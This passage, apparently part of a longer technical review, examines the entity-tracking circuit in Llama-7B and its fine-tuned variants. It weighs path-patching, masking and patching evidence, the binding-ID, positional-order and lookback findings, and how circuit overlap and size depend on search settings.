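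They suggest that the circuit may lack some heads that take part in normal operation, or that backup heads may have taken over once the others were removed. Path patching is badly suited to finding backup heads because it keeps all the other heads at their normal output while it tests one connection, so a backup head would not be triggered. The accuracy figures cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Missing heads would make the description of the circuit wrong, whereas backup heads would mean that it is correct for normal operation but doesn't cover what happens after heads are removed.

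The full-model column also shows which groups the model needs most. Removing the twenty Position Detectors lowers its accuracy from 66% to 4%, so it can do almost none of the task without them. Removing the five Structure Readers lowers accuracy by only eight points, which fits the finding that eight of the Position Detectors come too early in the model to receive anything from the Structure Readers. The link between these two groups is the weakest part of the account.

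### Choices that shape the scores

Path patching ranks heads but gives no natural cutoff, as Prakash and colleagues acknowledge, so they chose the initial group sizes of 50, 10, 25 and 5 themselves. Pruning only removes heads, so if the eleventh-ranked head in group B is useful, it could not have entered the circuit. This may partly explain the 21-point gap in that group. Prakash and colleagues also started with 200 nodes when they searched the arithmetic models, so the circuit sizes in different models partly reflect this choice.

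Accuracy records only whether the right word comes first, so it can miss large changes in how strongly a model favors that word. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) disabled small groups of heads in three models with about a billion active parameters each, and measured both accuracy and the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers. In OLMoE, disabling five heads reduced that gap from 3.95 to 0.95 on the task with Mary and John, while accuracy barely changed. Xu concludes that accuracy is the wrong main measure for such experiments.

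The concern applies to the pruning in Llama-7B. Path patching selected heads by their effect on the probability of the right answer, but the minimality rule used accuracy. The rule could therefore remove a head that affected the probability of "cup" but seldom changed whether "cup" was the top prediction. A faithfulness score based on probabilities or logits might be lower or higher than 1.00.

Mean ablation removes what differs between prompts from each head's output and keeps the average. If the experimenter averages over box prompts, the average can still contain what those prompts share, such as a signal that an object name should follow. The circuit then receives this signal without including the heads that produce it. Setting the outputs to zero, or taking them from a random other prompt, would remove different information and could change the score.

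The main limit on the claim is that Prakash and colleagues left all 32 MLP layers running, and these contain nearly two-thirds of Llama-7B's weights. Their result shows that 72 attention nodes together with every MLP reproduce the model's accuracy, but it does not show what the MLPs contribute or whether the model could do without most of them.

None of these choices is unusual for this kind of work. Together they affect which borderline heads are included in the circuit and the exact faithfulness score of 1.00 more than they affect the circuit's main structure. The attention-knockout results and the collapse in performance without groups A, B and C support that structure independently of the score.

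### The circuit as an answer key

Researchers have since treated the circuit as established. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI system can work out what the parts of a circuit do. They gave a system built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of a known circuit and twenty prompts, and let it design its own experiments. A second model, GPT-5, then matched the system's descriptions with the published ones. Four of the five people who published the original circuit took part in the study.

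Of the six circuits taken from earlier papers, the one for the box task was the largest. The key lists 64 nodes for it, including only five of the seven Position Transmitters and fourteen of the twenty Position Detectors. The original paper found evidence that the same numbers of heads in these two groups carry positional information.

The system did fairly well overall, but Haklay and colleagues argue that matching a published answer is weak evidence of skill. Claude could recite the circuit for the sentence with Mary and John from memory, including individual heads. For the box task, it said in every trial that it did not recognise the circuit, but it often guessed a mechanism that broadly resembled the published one. This is not hard to guess, because the prompt suggests that the model must find the statement about the right box and copy its object. Comparing the system's answer with a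 published one also ignores how the system reached it.

They also doubted the published labels. When the system's descriptions disagreed with the label "Value Fetcher", they tested all forty heads in that group on 500 prompts. According to the published description, these heads attend mainly to the correct object, but only twelve of them attended to it more than to any other token in over half of the prompts. Head 5 of layer 15 did so in 90% of prompts, and head 13 of layer 14 did in 2%. They also converted each head's output directly into a prediction of the next word. For five heads, the most probable word was an incorrect object from the prompt in more than half of the cases.

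A third test produced less evidence against the label. They replaced a head's output with its output on another prompt and counted how often the correct object became noticeably more probable, which would suggest that the head had been making the correct answer less likely. This happened in at most 18% of cases for any head. The model is also wrong on a third of these questions, so even a head that fits the Value Fetcher label should sometimes attend to the wrong object. The label fits the group as a whole better than it fits most of the individual heads, and a sentence such as "the Value Fetchers attend to the correct object" describes a tendency.

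Haklay and colleagues also tried to judge groupings without relying on anyone's descriptions. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should change the model's predictions little. They swapped the weights of each pair of heads, measured the change on 40 prompts, and calculated a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when heads are more interchangeable within their groups than across them. The published grouping of the box-task circuit scored 0.17. The system's own groupings averaged −0.13, and random groupings with the same group sizes as the system's averaged −0.24. A score of 0.17 is modest, and they present the method as a proof of concept, but it is some evidence that the four groups do different jobs.

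### Attention patterns and causal roles

The problem with the Value Fetchers is part of a wider one in naming heads, since a head that attends to the right place may not be responsible for the model's behavior. Xu tested whether attention identifies the responsible heads on four tasks in three models, Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. For each task, Xu picked the heads whose attention best fitted the task, disabled them with mean ablation, and compared the damage with that from disabling ten random sets of heads in the same layers.

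In a task that closely resembles the box task, the model reads where two people live, in the form "[name] lives in [city]", and must complete a repeated "[name] lives in". In Pythia 1B, Xu chose five heads that attended to the cities. Disabling them raised accuracy from 49% to 86%, while disabling random heads from the same layers lowered it by about 8 points.

Four of the five heads attended mainly to the first token of the prompt, whatever the prompt contained, and only secondarily to the cities. Disabling any one of the five on its own improved accuracy by 13 to 23 points. When Xu excluded heads of this type and chose five others, disabling those lowered accuracy by 16 points, as expected if they help.

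The same filter failed in OLMo 1B, where the set of heads it kept had almost no effect on the task. Of the five heads Xu first chose there, three helped, one harmed performance and one did nothing. Xu therefore recommends disabling heads one at a time. Xu notes that Pythia is the only clear case in the study where the chosen heads harmed performance, so it does not show how common such cases are.

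The Llama-7B circuit avoids the worst of this problem because Prakash and colleagues chose its heads by their effect on the answer and described their attention afterwards. The name "Structure Readers" is an exception. Path patching brought these heads into the circuit, but Prakash and colleagues could not establish what the heads carry, and named them after the tokens they attend to.

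## What the heads pass along: the position of the object, not its name

Path patching showed which heads in Llama-7B pass information to one another, but not what the information is. In the prompt about Box R, something travels from the "R" in the description to the "R" in the question and on to the last token, where the Value Fetchers use it to find "cup". Prakash and colleagues considered three possibilities:

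- **Object:** the heads pass along the word "cup" itself.
- **Label:** the heads pass along "R", and a later head searches for the object that belongs to R.
- **Position:** the heads pass along "third", and a later head picks the third object in the list.

All three predict the same answer unless the two prompts in a patching experiment have different objects and labels.

### Prompts that separate the three possibilities

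Prakash and colleagues illustrate their tests with three boxes, though the real prompts have seven. The original prompt puts a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, then asks about Box X, so the normal answer is "document". The alternate prompt puts a book in Box A, a cup in Box B and a computer in Box C. The experimenter patches the output of some heads from the alternate run into the original run. The predicted answer depends on which box the alternate prompt asks about:

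| Alternate prompt asks about | If the heads carry the object | If they carry the label | If they carry the position | Used to test for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box B | **cup** | no match | pot | object |
| Box Y | nothing to carry | **pot** | nothing to carry | label |
| Box C | computer | no match | **cross** | position |

The words in bold are the target answers, which count as success in each test. In the position test, the answer to the alternate prompt is "computer", the third object in its list. The third object in the original list is the cross. The word "cross" does not occur in the alternate prompt, and the original question is about the document. A model that answers "cross" has therefore combined "third" from the alternate run with the list of objects from the original run. In the object test, "cup" does not occur in the original prompt, so the model can answer "cup" only if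 the heads carry the word or something equivalent.

The label test is less natural. The alternate prompt asks about Box Y, which the prompt's description never mentions, so the question has no right answer. This isolates the label because there is no object or position to pass on. However, the test could miss a head that passes on a label only after finding the same label in the description.

### How the method finds the heads

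Patching one head at a time can miss heads that work together, and trying every combination is impractical because the twenty Position Detectors alone have about a million subsets. Prakash and colleagues instead used desiderata-based component masking (DCM), which learns the subset. *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (Davies, Nadeau and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method. A desideratum is a property that the wanted components should have, stated as a set of triples, each containing an original prompt, an alternate prompt and the target answer that the patch should produce.

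DCM gives each head $i$ an adjustable number $w_i$ between 0 and 1, called its mask weight. During the original run, it replaces the head's output with

$$w_i\, v_i + (1 - w_i)\, v_i^{\text{alt}}$$

where $v_i$ is the output the head would have produced and $v_i^{\text{alt}}$ is its output on the alternate prompt. A weight of 1 leaves the head alone, and a weight of 0 patches it fully. Training adjusts the mask weights to make the target more probable while patching few heads. Prakash and colleagues minimised

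$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\text{logit}_{\text{target}} + \lambda \sum_i (1 - w_i)$$

with $\lambda = 0.01$. The first term rewards a high logit for the target, and the second charges 0.01 for each fully patched head. In the original version of the method, rounding each weight to 0 or 1 at the end then gives the list of heads.

Davies and colleagues searched LLaMA-13B for the components that fetch a variable's value in a small arithmetic problem, and the result depended heavily on their desiderata, the requirements the components had to meet. They first required only that patching in activations from a problem with a different value should change the model's answer to the other problem's answer. The resulting mask did this 93% of the time, but it mostly contained late-layer MLPs, which probably write the finished answer. Patching the components that fetch the value should leave the answer unchanged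 when the other problem differs only in using subtraction instead of addition, or the reverse, but with this mask the model kept its answer only 11% of the time. Adding this second requirement produced a mask of nine attention heads and one MLP, which met the first requirement 84% of the time and the second 82%. It also worked on multiplication, which the training problems did not include.

Prakash and colleagues trained a separate mask for each desideratum, so they could not combine requirements in this way. Their choice of target words partly compensates for this, because a head that writes the answer itself would fail the position test by producing "computer".

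### What each group carries

They trained three masks for each of the four groups, on 1,000 generated examples. They then patched the selected heads on 500 new examples, repeating this ten times with different samples. The masks for the original circuit gave this division of labour:

| Group | Heads in the circuit | Heads selected | Information carried |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, Value Fetcher | 40 | 40 | the object |
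| B, Position Transmitter | 7 | 5 | its position |
| C, Position Detector | 20 | 14 | its position |
| D, Structure Reader | 5 | none | unknown |

The Position Detectors, at the "R" in the question, therefore obtain "third". The Position Transmitters copy it to the last token, and the Value Fetchers use it to find the third object and copy the word "cup". Only this last step involves the object itself. The token "cup" can encode that it is the third object because this depends only on earlier text, whereas its label comes later.

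The masks selected all forty Value Fetchers, but this is weak evidence that each head matters much by itself. Under the loss above, patching a head is worthwhile if it raises the target's logit by more than about 0.01, so even a head with little effect could be selected. Haklay and colleagues later found that fewer than a third of the forty attend mainly to the correct object in most prompts. The exclusions are more informative. Even with such a low threshold, the masks left out two Position Transmitters and six Position Detectors, so these heads probably do something other than carry position.

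The Structure Readers did not respond strongly to any of the three tests, so they are named only for their attention patterns. They may carry a kind of information the tests don't cover, such as the fact that a statement describes an object inside a box. If so, the circuit is still missing the source of the positional signal. Some component has to mark the "R" in the description as belonging to the third statement before a Position Detector can copy that mark, and the Structure Readers were the obvious candidates.

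### What counts as a position

"Third" could mean several things. All the statements in the standard prompt have the same form, so the third object is also at a fixed distance in tokens from the start of the text. To find out what the signal measures, Prakash and colleagues changed the alternate prompt in eleven ways. Each time, they patched the five selected Position Transmitters and counted how often the model named the expected object.

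| Change to the alternate prompt | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Extra words between the object and its box | 38 |
| No commas between statements | 38 |
| An extra comma after each object | 36 |
| An unrelated phrase at the start | 35 |
| An unrelated phrase at the end | 34 |
| An extra box statement at the end | 31 |
| An extra box statement at the start | 25 |
| Three extra box labels, without objects, before the relevant statement | 20 |
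| The relevant statement says that the object is *not* in the box | 18 |
| The relevant statement names the box before the object | 16 |
| The target is an object in a different place | 16 |

The last row appears to be a control. In the published example, the question is about the fifth object in the alternate list, and the target is the sixth object in the original list. The row's 16% score is close to the 14% expected from picking one of seven objects at random, and it gives a rough floor for the other scores.

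Adding words or changing punctuation made little difference, even though it moved the relevant object to a different token position. This is good evidence that the signal is not a distance in tokens.

Adding a whole box statement had more effect at the start than at the end, which suggests that the model counts statements from the beginning. In the published example with a statement added at the start, the question is about the fifth of eight objects, but the target is the fourth of seven. A model that counted from the beginning would name the fifth object instead of the target. The model still named the target 25% of the time, well above the floor, perhaps because the signal is imprecise and sometimes leads to a neighbouring object.

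Adding labels for empty boxes also disturbed the signal. If the model counts labels, the three extra ones would move the fourth object to seventh place. The published scores cannot confirm this because they omit the model's wrong answers.

The remaining changes lowered accuracy almost to its minimum. Saying that the wheel is *not* in Box G left the model with no object to retrieve, so the Position Transmitters may have had no position to send. Naming the box first makes the copying shortcut available again, because the statement then begins with the same words as the question. The model may therefore have solved the alternate prompt by copying, without using a position. We can learn little from either result about how the model represents position when it does use one.

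Prakash and colleagues speculate that the model numbers the pairings of box and object from the start of the text and also tracks what kind of pairing each one is. They say more work is needed to characterise the signal fully, and the scores support this. Even in the best cases, the patch produced the expected object only 38% of the time. We would not expect it to reach 100%, because the model answers only 66% of ordinary questions correctly and the patch changes only five heads. Still, a position carried by these heads explains only part of what the model does.

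### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found a similar signal in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*. Prakash and colleagues had followed the heads that move information, while Feng and Steinhardt studied the vectors that the model stores as it reads. In one of their texts, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the model has to name Bob's city. They proposed that the model attaches a mark, which they call a binding ID, to each name and each country, and that a name and a country from the same statement get matching IDs. To answer the question, the model finds the country whose ID matches Bob's.

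Their main experiment tested whether the mark is a separate vector that the model adds to the vector for the word:

$$\Gamma(a, k) = f(a) + b(k)$$

Here $\Gamma(a,k)$ is the stored vector for country $a$ in statement $k$, $f(a)$ depends only on the country, and the mark $b(k)$ depends only on the statement. If this is right, subtracting the average vector for countries in the first statement from the average for countries in the second cancels the country terms and leaves the difference between the two marks. Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference from 500 samples, added it to the first country's vector and subtracted it from the second country's vector, which should swap their marks.

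In LLaMA-30B, the swap lowered accuracy from at least 99% to between 0 and 3%, because the model now paired Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. Swapping the marks on the names had the same effect. Swapping both returned accuracy to at least 97%, as expected if the two swaps cancel out. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

In a separate experiment, Feng and Steinhardt changed the position information that the model uses for each token, so that the two names or the two countries effectively traded places in the text. The answers hardly changed, a result they call position independence. Despite the name, this is compatible with what Prakash and colleagues found, because Feng and Steinhardt changed a word's location in tokens, whereas Prakash and colleagues' signal concerns its place in the list. Prakash and colleagues' tests with extra words also suggest that the location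 in tokens matters little.

Together, the studies suggest that in the box circuit, "cup" and the "R" in the description might both get the mark for the third statement. The Position Detectors and Position Transmitters would copy the mark from "R" to the last token, and the Value Fetchers would attend to the object with the same mark. Prakash and colleagues left the connection between binding IDs and their circuit to future work.

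Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model of the Pythia and LLaMA families. Binding IDs from some tasks also worked in others. With three statements, where guessing would give 33% accuracy, binding IDs from a task about fruit restored accuracy on the task about capitals to 80%. Those from a task with longer answers restored it to only 47%. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task where the model uses a different method instead of binding IDs, which they call direct binding.

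### A direction for order

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found evidence that binding IDs have an order rather than being arbitrary marks. They ran the same simplified box task on Llama 2 7B and collected the vector at the box label in the question, which is where the Position Detectors write in Llama-7B. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers, the vectors lined up along one direction from the first box to the last.

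To find out whether the model uses this direction, they moved the vector for the first box along it in steps:

$$x^* = x + \alpha B^{\top}(Bx + \beta v)$$

Here $x$ is the vector at the label in layer 8, $B$ projects it onto the directions found by the analysis, $v$ is the size of one step, $\beta$ is the number of steps from 0 to 6, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. In one example, the list of objects was coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch, meat, and the question was about the first box. One step changed the answer from "coffee" to "stone" and two steps changed it to "map". Three steps gave "map" again, and four, five and six gave "string", "watch" and "meat", skipping "coat". Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the list covers a range along the direction, so one step can stay in the same range or jump over the next.

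On average, each object's logit peaked at roughly the expected number of steps. This also held for five other sentence types, such as sentences about people selling goods. The direction also appeared in Llama 3, Qwen 1.5, Pythia and FLoat-7B, and the FLoat-7B finding connects the result to the Llama-7B circuit.

Dai and colleagues also tested whether the direction encodes distance in tokens. When they put phrases of different lengths in front of the text, the direction still correlated strongly with the order of the boxes and hardly at all with the length of the phrase. This result agrees with the tests on the Position Transmitters and is stronger evidence, because it does not depend on a patch that often fails.

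In another test, they rewrote the text so that it mentioned the objects and boxes in the same order but did not say which object was in which box. The correlation between the order signals of corresponding objects and boxes fell only slightly, so the signal mostly encodes order rather than pairing. The model could match objects to boxes by their places in the two lists, which always gives the right answer in the box task. However, Prakash and colleagues found that saying an object is *not* in a box nearly abolished the effect of the Position Transmitters. Perhaps the order is always available and these heads pass it on only when the text states a suitable pairing, but neither study tested this.

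Dai and colleagues analysed only the label in the question. They say they do not know how the model creates the order signal or which heads use it. The circuit suggests which heads use the signal, but how the model creates it is still unknown. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports a related subspace for relational bindings. Steering the model along this subspace changed the output even after the researchers had perturbed the text, so the representation does not seem to depend on the text's exact arrangement.

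### Lookbacks

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with the same first author as the box-circuit paper, describes this kind of retrieval in much larger models. It analyses Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B on stories about what characters believe. For example, John fills a cup with beer while Mary fills a glass with wine, and neither can see what the other is doing. The model is then asked what one of them thinks is in a container.

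Prakash, Shapira and colleagues propose that the model finds the answer in two steps, which they call lookbacks. In each, the model stores a piece of information and an address at an earlier token. A later token holds a pointer that matches the address, and attention uses the match to fetch the information.

1. In the binding lookback, the question supplies the character and the container. The model matches their order IDs with those it stored in the story and retrieves the order ID of the contents.
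2. In the answer lookback, the model uses that order ID as a pointer to the word "beer" and copies the word to the last token.

The box circuit has roughly the same two steps. The Position Detectors use a label to find a position, and the Value Fetchers use that position to find a word. The Position Transmitters carry the position to the token where the second step begins.

The key evidence for this kind of account comes from interchange interventions, also called activation patching, which copy activations from one text into another. If the last token's activation at some layer holds a pointer to the object's position, the patched model should name the object at that position in the receiving text. If the activation already holds the answer, the model should output the word from the source text. An experimenter can therefore find the layer at which the model converts the pointer into a word.

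This strongly supports positional retrieval when the list is short. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues tested only two or three groups of bound items and asked only about the last item in a group. The results may not extend to longer lists or other word orders.

### When position is not enough

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested longer lists and found that position is only one of three signals models use. They ran nine instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on lists of up to twenty groups.

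One of their examples shows how they separated the signals. In the original text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the alternate text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They moved the whole residual stream at the last token from the alternate run into the original run, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. There are three possible results besides the original answer, "tea":

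- **Positional:** "jam", because Ann comes second in the alternate text and the second item in the original text is jam.
- **Lexical:** "ale", because the question was about Ann, and Ann loves ale in the original text.
- **Reflexive:** "pie", because the signal points to the alternate answer itself, and the original text also mentions pie.

With twenty groups in Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, position almost completely controlled the answer at both ends of the list but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Most of the other answers came from the lexical or reflexive signal, or were items near the one that the positional signal pointed to. In the middle, the positional signal is only approximate. The general pattern held across all nine models, and the signal became less reliable in the middle as the list grew from three groups to twenty.

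The reflexive signal resembles what the object hypothesis predicts, but it works as a pointer to the word. To check this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced the alternate answer with "cod", which was not in the original text. Moving the signal did not make the model answer "cod", because the text had no such word to point to. The same operation one layer later, after the model had retrieved the word, did produce "cod".

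This is a problem for the earlier tests on Llama-7B. The prompts in the three-box illustration share no objects, so a pointer to "cup" would have no target in the original prompt. The object test would miss such a pointer, and the position test would find no signal competing with position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues showed that when neither the lexical nor the reflexive pointer can find its target, the model relies on position alone, with noisy results. The 2024 tests are good evidence that the Position Detectors and Position Transmitters carry position, but they can't show that these heads carry nothing else.

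Word order makes it particularly likely that the reflexive signal is also involved. When the answer comes before the word in the question, as "cup" comes before "R", the lexical signal is unavailable. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models rely more on the reflexive signal in this case and more on the lexical signal when the answer comes last.

They also built a formula that predicts the logit of each item $i$ in the list from the three signals:

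$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the places that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to. The positional term is a bell curve whose width $\sigma$ depends on the place in the list, and each of the other terms adds to the logit of only one item. The weights were fitted to Gemma 2 2B on a task about musicians with twenty groups, and the formula's predictions were then compared with the model's probabilities after patching. A score of 1 means the two distributions are identical. The scores below are averages over questions about the three kinds of item in each group.

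| Signals in the formula | Similarity to the model |
|---|---|
| Blurred position, lexical and reflexive | 0.95 |
| Exact position, lexical and reflexive | 0.85 |
| Blurred position only | 0.76 |
| Lexical and reflexive only | 0.67 |
| Equal probability for every item | 0.50 |
| Exact position only | 0.44 |

Exact position alone does worse than no information at all, because it puts all the probability on one item and is often wrong. Gur-Arieh and colleagues treat this row as the prevailing view. The blurred-position row is a fairer test of the idea that the model relies mostly on position. It scores much better than exact position, but still well below the full formula.

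These scores come from patched runs that make the signals point to different items. In ordinary text they all point to the same item, and the model consistently gave the right answer when Gur-Arieh and colleagues aligned the positional signal with either of the others. So a weak positional signal in the middle of a list need not cause an error, because the other signals can make up for it. But when the researchers put filler sentences between the groups, the lexical signal weakened and the positional signal became more blurred. They suggest this may help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

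In these findings, as in the other studies, the signal depends on order or grouping, not on distance in tokens. The findings also fit Dai and colleagues' skipped coat, which one would expect if neighbouring places overlap, and Feng and Steinhardt's result that models confuse binding IDs whose vectors are close together. The studies disagree over whether position is sufficient, and the experiments in which it looks sufficient used two or three groups.

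The box task has seven boxes, so its list length falls between the short lists and the long ones. The low scores in the eleven position tests might come from averaging strong signals at the ends of the list with weak ones in the middle, but Prakash and colleagues did not report accuracy for each place in the list, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not test Llama-7B. Repeating the position test separately for each of the seven boxes, with alternate prompts that reuse the original objects, would show whether the Position Transmitters in the Llama-7B circuit also carry a reflexive pointer.

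## Whether the fine-tuned models use the same heads

The circuit described so far belongs to the base model. Prakash and colleagues traced it to learn how fine-tuning had affected it in Vicuna-7B, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, and they concluded that "primarily the same circuit" performs entity tracking in all four models. That conclusion can mean several things, some better supported than others.

Saying that a fine-tuned model uses the same heads can mean that the old heads are still enough for most of its accuracy, that a new search of the fine-tuned model from scratch finds the same heads, or that training added nothing. One of these can be true when another is false. For example, a model that kept its old circuit working and built another alongside it could still answer most questions with the old heads alone, even though training had added a great deal.

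Fine-tuning doesn't change the architecture, so Goat-7B and FLoat-7B have the same 1,024 attention heads as Llama-7B. Here, an "added" head is one that was not useful for the box task before fine-tuning but is useful afterwards.

### Running the old circuit in the new models

Prakash and colleagues applied the base model's list of 72 nodes, unchanged, to the fine-tuned models and ran the same faithfulness test on each. They copied no weights from the base model, so the listed heads ran with each fine-tuned model's own weights. They later repeated the test with the circuits they found in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B. The table gives each model's accuracy, in per cent, when only the heads in a given circuit are running normally.

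| Heads left running | Nodes | Llama-7B | Vicuna-7B | Goat-7B | FLoat-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | – | 66 | 67 | 82 | 82 |
| Llama-7B circuit | 72 | 66 | 65 | 73 | 72 |
| Goat-7B circuit | 175 | 77 | 76 | 81 | 79 |
| FLoat-7B circuit | 175 | 69 | 70 | 76 | 82 |

Random circuits of the same sizes scored between 0 and 2%.

In Vicuna-7B, the base model's circuit gets 65% and the full model gets 67%, a faithfulness of 0.97. Vicuna-7B also stays within one percentage point of the base model in every row of the table, so tuning on conversations seems to have barely changed this lookup.

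In the two arithmetic models, the old circuit recovers most of the accuracy but not all of it, with a faithfulness of 0.89 in Goat-7B and 0.88 in FLoat-7B. If arithmetic training had left the old circuit unchanged and produced the whole improvement elsewhere, the circuit would still score 66% against the full models' 82%, a faithfulness of 0.80. Only the range from about 0.80 to 1.00 therefore distinguishes the hypotheses, and the measured values fall near the middle of it.

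The 72-node circuit from Llama-7B scores 66% in that model, the same as the full model, and 73% in Goat-7B. If fine-tuning had bypassed the circuit, its score would have stayed at 66% or fallen, so at least part of the improvement passes through these nodes. The circuit gained seven points in Goat-7B and six in FLoat-7B, while the full models gained 16. On this measure, the old nodes account for somewhat less than half of the improvement, and the rest depends on other heads.

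Each score has a sampling error of about two points, so a seven-point gain is unlikely to be chance, though the margin isn't large. The agreement between the two models adds a little support, but both learned from the same arithmetic data.

The seven points also don't show that the heads themselves improved. Every MLP was running, and training could change the MLPs too in FLoat-7B. An MLP that prepared a cleaner signal for an unchanged head would also raise the circuit's score.

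In the conference abstract, Prakash and colleagues compare the fine-tuned model's circuit with the full base model. In the later version, they instead run the base model's circuit in the fine-tuned models and compare it with the full base model, which is more informative. This circuit outperforms the full base model only in the arithmetic models. In Vicuna-7B it scores 65%, against the base model's 66%.

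### Searching again from scratch

Prakash and colleagues then repeated the whole path-patching search in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, but did not report a new search in Vicuna-7B. Both searches found four groups of heads at the same token positions as before, in similar layers and with the same kinds of composition between the groups. The number before each arrow is how many candidate heads path patching found, and the number after it is how many remained after pruning.

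| Group | Llama-7B | Goat-7B | Shared with Llama-7B | FLoat-7B | Shared with Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Value Fetcher | 50 → 40 | 80 → 68 | 27 | 80 → 68 | 27 |
| B, Position Transmitter | 10 → 7 | 30 → 28 | 6 | 30 → 29 | 7 |
| C, Position Detector | 25 → 20 | 50 → 40 | 16 | 50 → 40 | 15 |
| D, Structure Reader | 5 → 5 | 40 → 39 | 5 | 40 → 38 | 5 |
| Total | 90 → 72 | 200 → 175 | 54 | 200 → 175 | 54 |

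In each arithmetic model, the new search found 54 of the base circuit's 72 nodes, or 75%. By chance, two random lists with these group sizes would share only about four nodes, or about seven if each random draw stayed within the layers that the Goat-7B groups cover.

Prakash and colleagues describe the larger circuits as approximately supersets of the base circuit. This is fair for groups B and D, where at most one node is missing, but generous for the Value Fetchers (group A). A third of the base model's forty Value Fetchers are absent from group A in each new circuit, and the missing heads partly differ between circuits, so only 19 of the forty appear in group A in both arithmetic models. Head 3 of layer 21, the example of a Value Fetcher in their diagram, is in the Goat-7B circuit but not in FLoat-7B's.

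Some of the missing heads have only changed groups. Five base-model Value Fetchers reappear in Goat-7B as Position Transmitters. Both groups act at the last token, and the search separates them by whether they affect the output directly or through the Value Fetchers' queries, so a head that does both could be placed in either group. If nodes are matched by head and token position, regardless of group, Goat-7B retains 59 of the 72 nodes and FLoat-7B retains 55.

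The 75% overlap can be compared with the overlap between the circuits of Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, which have less reason to differ. Both models learned from the same arithmetic problems and reached the same accuracy, and the searches used the same settings. Comparing the published lists shows that their circuits share 113 of 175 nodes, or 65%. The base circuit's overlap with each of them is at least as high, although a short list is more likely to fit inside a long one. Disagreement over a quarter of the nodes is therefore poor evidence that fine-tuning replaced anything, since it could just reflect instability in the lower part of a ranked list of heads.

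A fresh search in the fine-tuned models finds most of the heads in the base circuit, but 121 of the 175 nodes in each new circuit (69%) were not in the original.

### Did training add the other 121?

Prakash and colleagues treat the difference in size as real. They write that fine-tuning is "inserting additional components" into the circuitry for this task, and their project page describes the circuit in the arithmetic models as the same one with additional components. Their title and main conclusion, however, are easily read as meaning that nothing was added.

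But the difference in size, from 72 nodes to 175, doesn't measure growth, because most of it could come from the search settings. As the table shows, the base-model search began with 90 candidates and the other two with 200. Prakash and colleagues set both numbers by hand and give no reason for the difference. Pruning can only shorten a list, so the base circuit could never have had more than 90 nodes. The starting lists differ by a factor of 2.2 and the final circuits by 2.4.

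The Structure Readers show the problem most clearly. Prakash and colleagues allowed five candidates in the base model, Llama-7B, and kept all five, while in Goat-7B they allowed forty and kept 39. When nearly every candidate passes the pruning test, the size of the group depends mostly on the cutoff rather than on the model. A search of Llama-7B that allowed forty Structure Readers might have found more than five.

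Other studies show how much the size of a circuit depends on such rules. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, also fixed their numbers of candidate heads in advance, starting with 145, and pruning left 38 in Gemma 2 9B. Tang and colleagues instead cut each ranked list at its "elbow", the point where the scores stop falling steeply. One of their circuits in the small model Gemma 2 2B still performed too poorly, so they added heads one at a time until it reached 90% of the full model's score. The elbow method at least applies the same rule to every model, as a comparison before and after training requires.

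#### The extra heads in the base model

A better test is to run the larger circuits in the base model. With only the Goat-7B circuit running, Llama-7B scores 77%, compared with 66% for its own smaller circuit. The same switch raises Goat-7B's accuracy from 73% to 81%, so the larger circuit helps the base model at least as much as the fine-tuned one. If arithmetic training had turned useless heads into useful ones, the extra heads should have done nothing for Llama-7B, which never received that training.

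This suggests that many of the 121 extra nodes were already useful in the base model, and that the original search missed them because it stopped too early. The base circuit's failure on the completeness test for groups A and B had already suggested the same.

The FLoat-7B circuit supports this less strongly. In Llama-7B it scores 69%, three points above the full model, a difference within sampling error. It has as many nodes as the Goat-7B circuit and shares 113 of them, yet scores eight points lower in Llama-7B. Neither circuit includes all the nodes of the other, so the scores cannot show which heads cause the difference.

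#### Heads that work against the answer

A model can answer more questions correctly with most of its heads disabled. Prakash and colleagues suggest that the cause is *negative heads*, which push the model away from the correct object. Path patching adds a head to the circuit only if disrupting it makes the right answer less probable, so it leaves negative heads out. Disabling everything outside the circuit therefore disables the negative heads too, which can raise accuracy.

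Tang and colleagues saw the same thing in Gemma 2 2B, where the circuit for the opening description of the boxes beat the full model, and they offer the same explanation. Neither group tested this explanation directly. Finding the negative heads in Llama-7B would require disabling the heads outside the Goat-7B circuit a few at a time and checking which removals raise accuracy. Possibly no head specifically opposes the answer. Many heads do unrelated work that varies from prompt to prompt, and averaging their outputs would remove that variation, which might have been obscuring a weak signal.

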